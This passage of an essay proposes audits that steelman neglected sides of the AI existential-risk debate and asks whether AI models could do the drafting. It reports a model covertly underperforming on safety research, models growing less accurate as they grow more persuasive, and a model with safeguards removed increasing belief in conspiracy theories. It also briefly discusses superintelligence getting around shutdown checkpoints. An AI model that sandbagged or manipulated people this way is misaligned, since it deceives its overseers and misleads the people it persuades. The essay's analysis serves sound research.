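The money was also too little to pay for a long search. The prizes averaged about $1,700 per entry, which might reward someone for writing an essay on an argument she already had, but not for spending a year looking for a better one. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which took months of organised research and which Open Philanthropy called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

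### Can people steelman a case they reject?

Sceptics of AI existential risk argue mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and academics have seldom examined their arguments closely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to correct this imbalance. They rewrote three popular arguments as numbered premises and conclusions, and found all three wanting:

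- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to present harms has held steady or grown.
- AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so reducing those failings makes special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. They reply that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.
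- People will have several checkpoints at which to stop a dangerous AI, such as refusing to build it or switching it off. They reply that a superintelligence could get around the later checkpoints, and that companies and governments may fail to recognise the danger or cooperate at the earlier ones.

Clear premises make it easy to see where the arguments could be stronger. The distraction argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, including more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. As written, the premise is false if any one of them is missing. A defender would claim only that at least one occurs, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

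The conclusion of the checkpoints argument is that people can prevent catastrophe. A more careful sceptic would say only that each checkpoint offers some chance of preventing it, so the risk is lower but not zero. Swoboda and colleagues' reply about the later checkpoints also relies on defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including manipulation. Many sceptics doubt that such a system is possible soon, or that intelligence would give it so much power.

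The paper's choice of arguments is a bigger problem. The first two arguments are about where to direct attention and money, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% could accept both. The paper also leaves out the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was the most common optimistic argument about existential risk in the podcast study described earlier.

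Swoboda and colleagues say they were not aiming for accuracy about what individual critics believe, and they invite others to improve the arguments. The paper does not meet the definition of a steelmanning audit because no sceptic confirmed that the reconstructions were fair or the best available. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. This is another reason to ask sceptics to check the analysis, though it does not make the analysis wrong.

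The Turing tests suggest that people can describe a view they reject well enough for its holders to recognise it. Repairing its weak points is harder, because a critic who finds a flaw has what she wanted and can stop, while a supporter has a reason to try to fix it. An outsider can still write a useful first draft, but the view's holders should make the final revisions.

### A possible audit

An audit could combine these parts in five steps:

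1. Choose the neglected side for a particular audience before anyone starts writing. For readers of long essays on AI risk, this is the sceptical side. For a legislator who mostly meets industry lobbyists, it may be the concerned side.
2. Pay several teams of people who sincerely hold the view to build its case separately. Their pay should not depend on the result. They should record every idea they try, including those they drop, which would give a rough count of n.
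3. Ask other holders of the view to judge the result. They should compare it with their side's best existing essays without knowing who wrote each one, and say whether they accept it as their own view.
4. Have one editor bring the new case and the other side's best case to the same length and style. Readers who do not know which case the audit paid for then read both in random order.
5. Publish the readers' estimates from before and after, along with the objections that neither side could answer, whatever the outcome.

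The organisers should also run the procedure on a question whose answer is known. If a well-funded case for a false claim typically moves readers by ten points, a ten-point shift towards scepticism about AI risk would mean little.

This need not be expensive by the field's standards. One per cent of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024 would pay eight people $200,000 each for a year. Fantl's warning applies here too, since a company could commission such a case and advertise it as a neutral audit. A sponsor with a stake in the answer should therefore not control the choice of side, the teams or the readers.

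### Could AI models do the searching?

AI models could greatly reduce the work in the second step, because a model can draft a hundred arguments for each side in an afternoon. But drafts from one model are likely to share many ideas, so a hundred may amount to only a few independent attempts. It would help to use models from several developers and to count the distinct causal mechanisms in the drafts.

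The models may also favour one side. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, but less so when the researchers told the models to be neutral. There seems to be no similar measurement for AI existential risk. The direction of any slant there is hard to guess, because models are trained on many essays about the danger but built by companies that sell AI.

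A draft can be persuasive and still be inaccurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model increased belief in the theories about as much as it reduced it, so the truth had no clear advantage in these conversations. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. An audit should therefore check the facts in every draft before anyone compares how convincing the drafts are.

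Giving a model the same budget for each side does not guarantee equal effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research. An organiser could look for such a gap by giving the model matched tasks with known answers, half framed as work for one side and half for the other.

People should still do the judging. In May 2024, ChatGPT was given the same task as the human readers in the test of Democrats and Republicans, and it accepted even more fake statements as real than they did. Newer models may be better at this, but a model's approval cannot show that sceptics accept a case as theirs.
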